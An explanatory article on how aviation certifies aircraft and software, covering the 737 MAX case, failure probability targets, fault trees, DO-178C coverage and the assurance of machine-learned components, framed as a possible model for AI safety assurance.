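# Aviation Safety Assurance and Human Factors as a Model for Autonomous and AI Systems

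## Aviation safety practice and why AI developers study it

In civil aviation, manufacturers, airlines, regulators and accident investigators all take part in a formal system for deciding whether an aircraft is safe enough to carry passengers, and for correcting the aircraft when experience shows that the decision was wrong. The system covers people as well as hardware and software, because an argument that an aircraft is safe usually depends at some point on a pilot noticing a fault or an engineer catching a mistake. Developers of artificial intelligence study this system because airline flying was once fairly dangerous and is now extremely safe. They also face a similar problem in deciding whether to release complicated machines before anyone has seen all the ways those machines can fail.

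*Assurance* means the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Certification* is narrower: a regulator's formal finding that a design meets the applicable safety rules. A company can produce assurance on its own, but only a legally authorized body can certify. *Human factors* is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they work with equipment, procedures and each other, and the use of that knowledge in design.

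### The institutions

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for civil aircraft, approves designs, and oversees factories and airlines. It also runs air traffic control. The FAA says its certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves designs for the EU. A manufacturer that wants to sell worldwide needs approval from both agencies, and they cooperate so that neither has to repeat all of the other's work.

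The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency through which 193 states agree on common standards. It audits governments to check whether each has the laws, inspectors and technical expertise to oversee its own aviation, but it does not certify aircraft. The worldwide average audit score was 69 per cent in 2025, and ICAO lists a shortage of qualified technical staff among the most common weaknesses.

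Accident investigators are separate from regulators because they may have to conclude that a regulator made the mistake. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order the FAA or an airline to adopt them. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that founded ICAO, the state where an accident happens is responsible for investigating it.

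### One aircraft, from application to correction

Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012. In American law, Part 21 of the regulations governs the approval procedure, and Part 25 sets the standards that a large airliner must meet (Sovero, 2026, *Aircraft Certification*). The date of application determines which version of the standards applies, according to the handbook chapter *7.12 Type Certification*.

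The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the route for a new aircraft into seven phases. After the opening paperwork, the FAA sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design must meet, and adds special conditions for features that existing rules do not cover. The manufacturer then writes a plan for each regulation, stating whether it will demonstrate compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA judges whether the proposed method is sound and agrees on what result will be acceptable. This step deserves attention outside aviation because the two sides settle what will count as evidence before the manufacturer has it. Engineers also grade each possible failure by severity. Inspectors check that the prototypes match the drawings, the FAA authorises and oversees flight tests, and a final board confirms that the manufacturer has met every requirement. The FAA delegates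 authority to make some of the findings to manufacturers' own employees.

The MAX was a major revision of an older 737, so the FAA amended the existing approval instead of starting afresh. According to the FAA, amendments typically take three to five years and new types five to nine; this one took about five, ending in March 2017. The process ends with a type certificate, which approves a design but, as the textbook *Airworthiness* points out, does not authorise any particular aircraft to fly. Each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. A manufacturer that also holds a production certificate may build duplicates of the approved design and obtain airworthiness certificates for them "without further showing", in the words of the FAA's *Production Certificates*. This is efficient, but it also means that every copy contains any error in the approved design.

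Airlines began flying the Boeing 737 MAX in May 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down based on a reading from one sensor. FAA specialists had tested the flight controls, including MCAS, in flight. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases a false sensor reading had triggered MCAS repeatedly. Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators led the two inquiries, and the NTSB took part on behalf of the United States, where the aircraft was designed.

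The regulator's main tool after certification is the airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The FAA issued one in November 2018, between the two MAX crashes. It required operators to add instructions for handling the fault to the flight manual, so it relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond correctly. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the fleet. In November 2020 it issued a new directive that required revised flight-control software and new crew instructions, among other changes, before US airlines could return the MAX to service.

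### The accident record and what it can prove

According to figures ICAO published in July 2026, scheduled airlines had 2.2 accidents per million departures in 2025, including 0.11 fatal accidents per million, or about one in every nine million departures. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives the first generation of jet airliners a ten-year average of 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights in about 1981. The two fatal accident rates cover different sets of aircraft, so the ratio between them is rough. The statistician Arnold Barnett and his co-author Jan Reig Torra made a cleaner comparison by using one measure throughout, a passenger's chance of dying per boarding. They found one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying Keeps Getting Safer*.

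Even the count for a single year depends on definitions. Air India flight 171 crashed shortly after take-off in June 2025 and killed 260 people, more than any other accident that year. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), includes the crash, as does ICAO. Airbus leaves it out because investigators have not yet classified the cause, and Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) also leaves it out.

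| Publisher | What it covers | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Air India 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Scheduled flights by aeroplanes over 5,700 kg | 4 | Included |
| IATA | Commercial flights by jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg | 8 | Included |
| Airbus | Mainly Western-built jets with over 40 seats | 3 | Left out |
| Boeing | Most commercial jets over 27,216 kg | 3 | Left out |

Airline flying is very safe by any of these measures, but it is much harder to say which practice made it so, because several were introduced over the same period. According to Airbus, the industry took up human factors in the 1970s, and crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and work as a team, became standard in the 1980s. Airliners with electronic displays and better navigation entered service in 1980, and those with computer-mediated flight controls in 1988. In the 1990s, attention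 turned to how whole organisations manage safety. Airbus credits the displays and terrain warnings of the 1980s generation with an 87 per cent fall in the rate of accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. This is better evidence than the overall trend because it links particular devices to the kind of accident they are meant to prevent. However, the crews of those aircraft were also getting the newer training, which may explain part of the fall.

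Comparisons between airlines have a similar problem. According to IATA, airlines on the register of its safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for the rest. The audit may well help, but an airline able to pass it is also likely to have newer aircraft, better airports and a stronger national regulator, and the figures do not separate these effects. Barnett and Torra sorted countries into tiers by safety record and found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the bottom tier as in the top one. Airlines everywhere buy from much the same manufacturers, so design approval cannot account for the whole safety record.

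Aviation also has few accidents to learn from. ICAO counted ten fatal accidents in 2024 and four in 2025. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, a split of fourteen accidents at least this favourable to 2025 would occur by chance about one time in eleven. Deaths rose from 296 to 387, mostly because of a single crash.

Organizations tend to explain aviation's safety record by the things they know best. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture but concentrates on technology. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* credits clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, testing and the management of risk in service. Boeing says it is putting more resources into studying flights that go well, to understand "what's working and why", which suggests that the reasons for the record are unclear even to a manufacturer with decades of accident data.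 Anyone who proposes to copy a particular aviation practice therefore needs evidence about that practice, not just the industry's overall safety record.

### Automation, autonomy and AI

*Automation*, *autonomy* and *AI* mean different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Automation means using a machine to perform a task, and autonomy means performing a task without human direction. AI is one family of techniques that engineers may use for either. Kim Wasson, who leads autonomy certification at the aircraft maker Joby, told a panel covered by Aerospace America that autonomy describes how a system should behave, while AI is a choice about how to build it. Natasha Neogi of NASA added that engineers had already put autonomous systems into space without AI.

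Collision avoidance shows how automation, autonomy and AI differ. An airliner's Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. Engineers designed its logic around scenarios, and the pilots normally fly the manoeuvre, so the system is automated but neither autonomous nor AI. According to the FAA, the newer version, ACAS X, replaces that logic with risk models developed through machine learning. It therefore uses AI, but the pilots still fly the manoeuvre. If a designer instead connected the older logic directly to the flight controls and gave the pilots no part in the manoeuvre, the system would be autonomous without using AI.

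The two changes raise separate problems for assurance. Replacing hand-written logic with a learned model changes the evidence that engineers can offer about the software, while removing the pilot changes who is left to catch an error. Pilots' responses also carry risks. Boeing lists two accidents in 2025 in which an airliner's response to a TCAS instruction seriously injured someone.

For similar reasons, the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) discourages talk of "autonomous aircraft" and focuses instead on which tasks a machine performs. It sorts automation into four categories. *Assistive* automation helps the pilot do a task. *Supervised* automation does the task while the pilot monitors it, ready to take over. *Alternative* automation needs no supervision while running, but the pilot can do the task and must do so in conditions the automation cannot handle. The FAA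 defines *autonomous* more strictly than everyday usage does, as automation of a task that the pilot has no means of doing. Such automation must therefore cope with every possible operating condition.

### Two uses of the aviation model

One use of aviation safety practice is to approve AI in aviation itself. The FAA's roadmap deals with AI in aircraft. EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020, revised it in 2023 and followed it in 2024 with guidelines for companies that want to certify AI systems, according to AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024). The *AAM National Strategy* (2026), an American plan for new kinds of air transport, calls for air traffic control tools that can work with outside services built on AI. In all this work, the rules, the regulator and the intended function already exist, but it is still unclear whether a component that engineers fitted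 to data can meet a standard written for components designed line by line.

The other use is to borrow aviation's methods for AI in general. A company that trains a general-purpose language model has no type certificate to apply for, and its product may have no single stated use. It can still decide in advance what evidence would justify a release, or ask outsiders to check that evidence. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures that opened in 2020, took aviation's incident records as one of its models. The FAA does not argue for applying aviation's methods elsewhere. It calls aviation "unique" in how it achieved its safety record and wants AI placed in the context of aviation, "rather than aviation within an AI context". Success in the first use would also prove little about the second. Approval of a neural network that only locates runways, for example, would be poor evidence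 about a chatbot that people consult on medicine and law.

Human factors matter in both uses because a person is often the last safeguard. The FAA wants engineers to treat problems between people and automation as human-factors problems, whether or not AI is involved, unless the AI adds a risk that other automation lacks. Its automation framework lists several problems that predate AI. Designers make assumptions about pilots that may not hold in real operations. Pilots come to rely too much on a system or lose the skills to work without it. Automation can reduce workload on an ordinary flight but increase it when something fails.

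A programmer who approves an AI agent's changes to a company's software is in much the same position as a pilot monitoring an autopilot. If the developer's safety argument depends on the programmer spotting a bad change in time, and the programmer does not, the argument fails, however well the agent scored in testing. The panel in Aerospace America noted that aviation rules require crews to understand how a system behaves, but not its inner workings. Wasson put the burden on designers to make it possible for people to do what the system requires of them. The FAA objects to words such as "teaming" and "assistant", which companies outside aviation use to sell AI, because it believes they give pilots a false picture of what the automation can do.

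## Setting a safety target for each possible failure

In the United States, the main definition of "safe enough" for the systems of large airliners is 14 CFR 25.1309, a federal regulation that the FAA rewrote in August 2024. It requires the manufacturer to work out how each function could fail, how bad the result would be, and how rare the failure must therefore be, rather than setting an overall safety score for the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular numbered AC 25.1309-1B, describes one acceptable way of doing this, though manufacturers may propose others.

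### From functions to allowable probabilities

The work starts with a *functional hazard assessment*. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems do, then ask how each function could fail. They do this before the detailed design exists, so they study functions rather than parts. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complex, but the failures to consider are false alerts, misleading information and the loss of predictions. Engineers call each such effect on the aircraft and its occupants a *failure condition*.

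They then grade its severity, taking account of the phase of flight, the weather and the crew's ability to cope. It makes no difference whether the regulations require the equipment. Position lights are compulsory, but their failure may have only minor effects, while an autopilot may be optional and still able to cause a catastrophe. The grade determines the allowable probability:

| Severity | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on passengers and others | Effect on pilots | Legal term | Probability per flight hour |
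|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | None | None | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly reduced margins | Distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduced margins | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Too much distress or work to perform reliably | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
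| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Multiple deaths | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure, 10⁻⁹, is one in a billion. The regulation uses only the legal terms, and the numbers come from the circular. In law, an "extremely improbable" condition is one that nobody expects to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA treats the numbers as orders of magnitude because data on component failures are rarely precise. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, it may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit. But a calculation that meets the limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

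Every later stage depends on the list of failure conditions and their grades. A failure condition that nobody thought of has no target, and a catastrophic one that engineers grade as hazardous gets a target a hundred times too lenient. Failures that are individually minor or major can be catastrophic together. The grades also depend on assumptions about pilots. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If specialists judge that pilots would recognise a failure and could deal with it without excessive workload, the analysis may assume that they will.

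### Where one in a billion comes from

The target began as a budget for Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA, British regulators put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10 per cent of such accidents. They concluded that systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. This limit covered all catastrophic failure conditions together, so checking it meant analysing every one and adding up the results, which proved onerous. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share:

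10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept its numerical values. The weakest part of the reasoning is the figure of one hundred catastrophic failure conditions, which was assumed, not counted. An aircraft with a thousand such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would meet every individual target but exceed the original risk budget tenfold.

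Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies for 30 years. A failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a one-in-ten chance of happening at all in that fleet. They considered this target reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems. With a hundred failure conditions at that rate, the fleet would suffer about ten catastrophes over those 30 years.

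The FAA says that the figures are not goals for the accident rate, and it defends them by saying that the whole method has given acceptable results in service. The accident record is consistent with this. Even if every flight in 2025 had lasted only an hour, ICAO's fatal accident rate would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour from all causes, close to what the British regulators allowed for systems alone. But the same aircraft also had to survive any single failure, which may explain much of the low rate.

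### Two channels and a shared cause

Section 25.1309 prohibits designs in which a single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophic failure condition. With only a probability target, a manufacturer could build an aircraft that one broken part would destroy, as long as calculations showed that the part was reliable enough. The FAA makes an exception if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure would not occur, but it does not accept a probability calculation as a reason for that conclusion. Separate rules cover a few special cases, such as an engine rotor that bursts through its casing.

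Engineers usually combine two analyses to show compliance for the most severe failure conditions. A *failure modes and effects analysis* starts from the parts and works upwards, examining how each one can fail and how that would affect the aircraft. A *fault tree* starts from a failure condition and works downwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An AND gate in the tree joins events that must all happen, so engineers multiply their probabilities if the events are independent. An OR gate joins events that are each sufficient, and engineers can add their probabilities if these are small. The upward analysis typically covers only the main ways in which a part fails, so it may miss an obscure failure, such as an intermittent short circuit that stops a monitor from detecting a bad signal. Engineers can use the fault tree to work out where to look for such a failure.

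Suppose that two computer channels perform the same function, and that losing both would be catastrophic. In this invented example, each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the average flight lasts two hours, and both channels work at take-off. The fault tree has a single AND gate:

- One given channel fails during the flight: 10⁻⁵ × 2 = 2 × 10⁻⁵
- Both channels fail during the flight: (2 × 10⁻⁵)² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰
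- Average per flight hour: 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ 2 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

The design beats the target by a factor of five. Suppose that 1 per cent of channel failures come from a fault that disables every channel at once, such as the loss of a shared power supply. That event has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and it enters the tree through an OR gate because it is enough by itself to make the system fail.

| Design | Independent failures | Shared cause | Total per flight hour |
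|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels, nothing shared | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Three channels, 1% of failures shared | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |

The shared cause makes the result 500 times worse, and a third channel would barely help. To get back under 10⁻⁹, the designers would have to cut shared-cause failures to fewer than one in 12,500 channel failures. Even then, the FAA could reject the design, because it treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

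Engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for connections between parts that appear separate on a diagram. They check which parts sit close together in each zone of the aircraft. They study outside events, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, that could damage several systems at once. They also look for mistakes in design, manufacturing or maintenance that could affect every channel in the same way.

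### Failures that nobody has noticed

The calculation above assumed that both channels worked at take-off. But a backup can fail unnoticed, because it isn't used until the main channel fails. The FAA calls this a *latent failure*. Suppose the second channel is a standby that mechanics check every 100 hours. By the end of that period, the chance that it has already failed is about 10⁻⁵ × 100 = 10⁻³. The probability of losing both channels is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the limit. Mechanics would have to check the standby every ten hours to reduce this to 10⁻⁹.

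In the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice that introduced the new rule, the agency acknowledged that its existing regulations did not prevent it from approving an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one more could cause a catastrophe. EASA had added criteria for hidden failures in January 2020. Manufacturers seeking US approval must now eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, and otherwise keep the time for which they can stay hidden to a minimum. If two failures together would be catastrophic, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also show that:

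- adding further fault tolerance is impractical;
- once a hidden failure has occurred, the remaining risk of catastrophe is "remote", or about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less;
- the hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

An FAA example shows why the agency did not rely on the one-in-a-billion target alone. An active failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The hidden failure that would make it catastrophic occurs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours. The combined probability is 10⁻⁹ for a 2.5-hour flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which meets the target. But the probability that the hidden failure is present could reach 4 in 1,000, so the design does not comply. In a fleet of 1,000 such aircraft, as many as four could be flying with the hidden failure undetected, and the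 active failure would then be catastrophic.

In another of the FAA's examples, the hidden failure has a probability of only 10⁻⁵, but the component that would then keep the aircraft safe fails too often, at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. In both examples, multiplying the probabilities lets one very reliable component make up for a less reliable one, and the new rule limits how far a manufacturer can rely on that.

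### Three billion hours of testing

A fault tree reaches 10⁻⁹ by multiplying larger probabilities, which engineers can measure. Testing a complete system directly against the target is another matter. If failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than λ, the test must be so long that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it without a failure:

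e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3.0 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

One copy of the system running day and night would need about 342,000 years to complete the test, and a thousand copies would need 342. A single failure during the test would raise the required test time to about 4.7 billion hours. Service experience would also provide too little evidence. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours in 30 years, and if none of them ever had the failure, the operators could claim a failure rate no lower than 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour with the same confidence.

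*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, applied this reasoning to software and examined the two most promising ways around it. One is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to failure data from an experimental program and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. The last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Returns diminish because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause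 any.

The other way is to treat software like hardware and add redundancy. Separate teams write several versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per run. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If they are not, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². Assuming independence is reasonable for physical faults in computers with separate casings and power supplies, but programmers given the same specification may make the same mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Those programs were fairly unreliable. For very reliable ones, the test would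 again take too long, so nobody can show by experiment that the versions are independent enough.

These arguments do not apply equally to all software. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the problem after two decades. They said that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that testers then had to worry more about whether they could trust the test equipment and the method of judging each answer. They also denied ever having proposed a fixed limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

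In practice, aviation leaves software errors out of the failure-probability calculation. Engineers put hardware failure rates into the fault tree and develop the software with a degree of rigour, its development assurance level, that depends on the severity of a failure. Littlewood and Strigini described this approach as demanding a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Others have used the same facts to defend the approach, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators are right not to demand a demonstration. The two sides disagree about how much careful development reveals about the eventual failure rate, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence on that question. A manufacturer's claim that a system containing critical software meets the one-in-a-billion target therefore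 rests partly on a judgement about how people wrote the software, as well as on calculation.

### From errors per image to hazards per flight hour

Developers routinely measure how often a machine-learned component is wrong, which gives them an error rate that ordinary software lacks. This rate is per input, so it must be converted before it can be compared with a safety target, which is set in hazards per flight hour. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the conversion for a camera and neural network that look for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warn the pilots if they are about to pass one. The pilots are also looking for the signs, so losing the warning is a minor failure condition, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

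An earlier fault tree gave the sign detector a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Assuming two signs per flight, Pai allows it to miss a sign with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. As the aircraft approaches, the network examines 12 images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If errors in different images are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure for a miss rate p:

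P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

This reaches the target when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, four times better than the target, so a network that is wrong on one image in ten appears to be good enough.

Two signs with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ each give 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Under the FAA's circular for large airliners, if a failure matters in only one phase of flight, engineers divide its probability per flight by one hour, so the result here is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. Dividing by Pai's average flight of four hours would give 10⁻⁴, but the FAA does not let manufacturers average a taxiing hazard over hours of cruising.

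The acceptable error rate also depends on how an error affects the rest of the system, so an accuracy figure is little evidence of safety until someone has worked out those effects. Butler and Finelli considered a controller that receives ten inputs a second, where an error on any one could make the system fail. To keep the chance of failure at 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, it could be wrong on only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its inputs. Pai's network can be wrong on a tenth of its inputs because a single wrong answer has no effect and a failure has only minor consequences.

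The weak point in the sign calculation is independence. The 12 images show the same sign, seconds apart, in the same light. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. Suppose that in 1 per cent of approaches the glare is so bad that the network misses the sign in 90 per cent of images, while in the other 99 per cent it misses 9.19 per cent. The average miss rate is still exactly 0.1, but the system almost always fails in the glare:

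0.01 × 0.999 + 0.99 × 0.00003 ≈ 0.01

| How the network's errors occur | Average miss rate per image | Chance of missing a sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| Mostly in the 1% of approaches with glare | 0.1 | 10⁻² | 50 times |
| In all 12 images or none | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ | 500 times |

Sunlight plays the same role here as the shared power supply in the earlier example. The system would meet the target only if such glare affected fewer than about one approach in 6,700. A developer who reported only the average accuracy would not discover the difference.

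Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He says the assumption of independence is used only to set the requirements, and that developers must then test the component on realistic sequences of images. This approach is sound if developers test whether the system misses a sign across the whole sequence, not just in single images. The glare example shows that meeting the per-image requirement is not enough. Pai also leaves out false alarms and misread signs, and says that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

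Testing whole signs is feasible here. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss probability is no higher than 2 × 10⁻⁴, the developer would need about 15,000 separate approaches to signs without a miss, or about 7,500 flights at two signs each. The approaches would have to include glare, rain and unfamiliar airports as often as real operations do, and the result would hold only while that mix of conditions stayed the same. If a missed sign were catastrophic and nothing else could catch the error, a target of 10⁻⁹ per approach would require about three billion approaches without a miss.

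## Approving software and machine-learned components

Engineers can measure how long a metal bracket takes to wear out, but software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the start and has the same effect whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Because testing cannot show that such inputs are rare enough, regulators judge critical software by how thoroughly its developers looked for mistakes.

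Two industry standards describe how to organise the search. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published ARP4754B in 2023 for aircraft and their systems. RTCA, another American standards body, published DO-178C in 2011 for software. Neither is law, but the FAA accepts DO-178C as one way of complying with its rules, and almost every manufacturer of airliner software uses it.

### Levels A to E

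Under ARP4754B, engineers use the functional hazard assessment to assign each function a *development assurance level*, based on the worst failure condition to which a mistake in that function could contribute. They write requirements for the aircraft and divide them among its systems, then among individual items of software and hardware. At each stage they have to validate the requirements (check that they are correct and complete) and later verify the product (check that it meets them).

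Independence between functions can lower the required level. If a catastrophe would require two independent functions to go wrong, the manufacturer may develop one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. The reasoning is similar to that for two hardware channels, but it doesn't use numerical probabilities. Separate teams working on different designs are less likely to make mistakes that combine.

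DO-178C then turns the level into a list of objectives for the software team:

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Of which need an independent check | Code coverage that tests must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

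Most of the objectives already apply at level C. Moving up to level A mainly changes who does the checking and how thoroughly the tests exercise the code.

The team begins with high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do. It refines them into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Engineers record links from each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. This *traceability* lets them find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for. When a check must be independent, someone other than the author of the work being checked must perform it.

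Testers derive their tests from the requirements, because a tester who reads the code to find out what it should do is likely to accept the programmer's mistakes as correct. The team then measures *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. If the tests missed some code, the team must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

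These checks compare software with its requirements, so they give much less protection when the requirements are wrong. More thorough testing of MCAS's code would probably not have prevented the two 737 MAX crashes, because Boeing had specified that the software should act on readings from a single sensor.

### Three conditions, four tests

Ground spoilers are panels that rise from an airliner's wings after landing to reduce lift. Suppose that they should deploy if the pilot has armed them and either the landing gear is compressed or the wheels are spinning:

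deploy = armed AND (compressed OR spinning)

This simplified rule shows what each level requires. Level C requires tests that run every statement in the program, and test 1 below does this by making the spoilers deploy. Level B also requires the decision to come out both true and false, which tests 1 and 2 achieve. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in arming, tests 1 and 3 only in compression, and tests 3 and 4 only in wheel spin. The correct outcome changes within each pair, so these four tests are sufficient.

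| Test | Armed | Compressed | Spinning | Correct program | Program with spin signal reversed | Program with brackets misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay down | Stay down | Stay down |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay down | Deploy (wrong) | Stay down |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Deploy | Stay down (wrong) | Deploy |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Stay down | Stay down | Deploy (wrong) |

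One faulty program reads the wheel-spin signal backwards. Tests 1 and 2 do not reveal this, but the extra tests for level A do. The other program uses "(armed AND compressed) OR spinning". It passes all the first four tests, even though it would deploy spoilers the pilot had not armed. Replacing test 2 with test 5 would expose the mistake, and the new set would still satisfy MC/DC, because tests 4 and 5 differ only in arming. Two sets of tests can therefore achieve the same coverage but catch different errors.

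Testing every combination would catch both errors, and with three conditions that takes only eight tests. With ten conditions it takes 1,024, while MC/DC can take as few as 11. MC/DC is a compromise between the two-test minimum and testing every combination, which soon becomes unmanageable. It also cannot detect missing code. If the program ignored wheel spin, the tests could fully cover the two remaining conditions, and only a test based on the requirement would reveal the omission.

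### What coverage misses in a neural network

A neural network can compute the spoiler rule with a single artificial neuron. It counts each true condition as 1, multiplies it by a number called a weight, and compares the total with a threshold:

deploy if (2 × armed) + (1 × compressed) + (1 × spinning) ≥ 3

This gives the right answer in all eight cases. But the code now contains only one comparison, so two tests achieve full MC/DC, such as one with every condition true and one with every condition false. If training had set the first weight to 3 instead of 2, the spoilers would deploy in flight as soon as the pilot armed them. Both tests would still pass and coverage would be complete, because the mistake is in the weight and the code is the same.

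Large networks also lack traceability. The requirement that unarmed spoilers stay down is met because two weights of 1 add up to less than the threshold of 3, and all three numbers also help to meet other requirements. An engineer can trace this with three weights, but the FAA says nobody can trace the arithmetic of a network with thousands of weights to higher-level requirements.

The rule for spoilers fits in a sentence, but nobody can specify pixel by pixel what a runway looks like. Developers instead collect labelled images, which take the place of detailed requirements. If none of the images shows a runway in snow, a requirement is missing, but a reviewer who read only the written requirements would not notice. The FAA goes further and treats the trained network itself as the low-level requirements, which leaves no separate description to check it against. A failure modes and effects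 analysis also becomes difficult, since engineers may be unable to identify how a network can behave abnormally.

The industry reached a similar view some time ago. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, reviewed the existing standards in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) and outlined what a new one would need. The committee's presentation on that new standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), describes existing practice as design "by humans for humans". Reviewers can read such a design and question its author.

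The FAA treats a trained model as a mathematical function, and regards putting that function into an aircraft computer as "entirely traditional" engineering. Developers can therefore still use DO-178C, the existing software standard, to show that the computer multiplies by the specified weights, but they need other evidence that those are the right weights.

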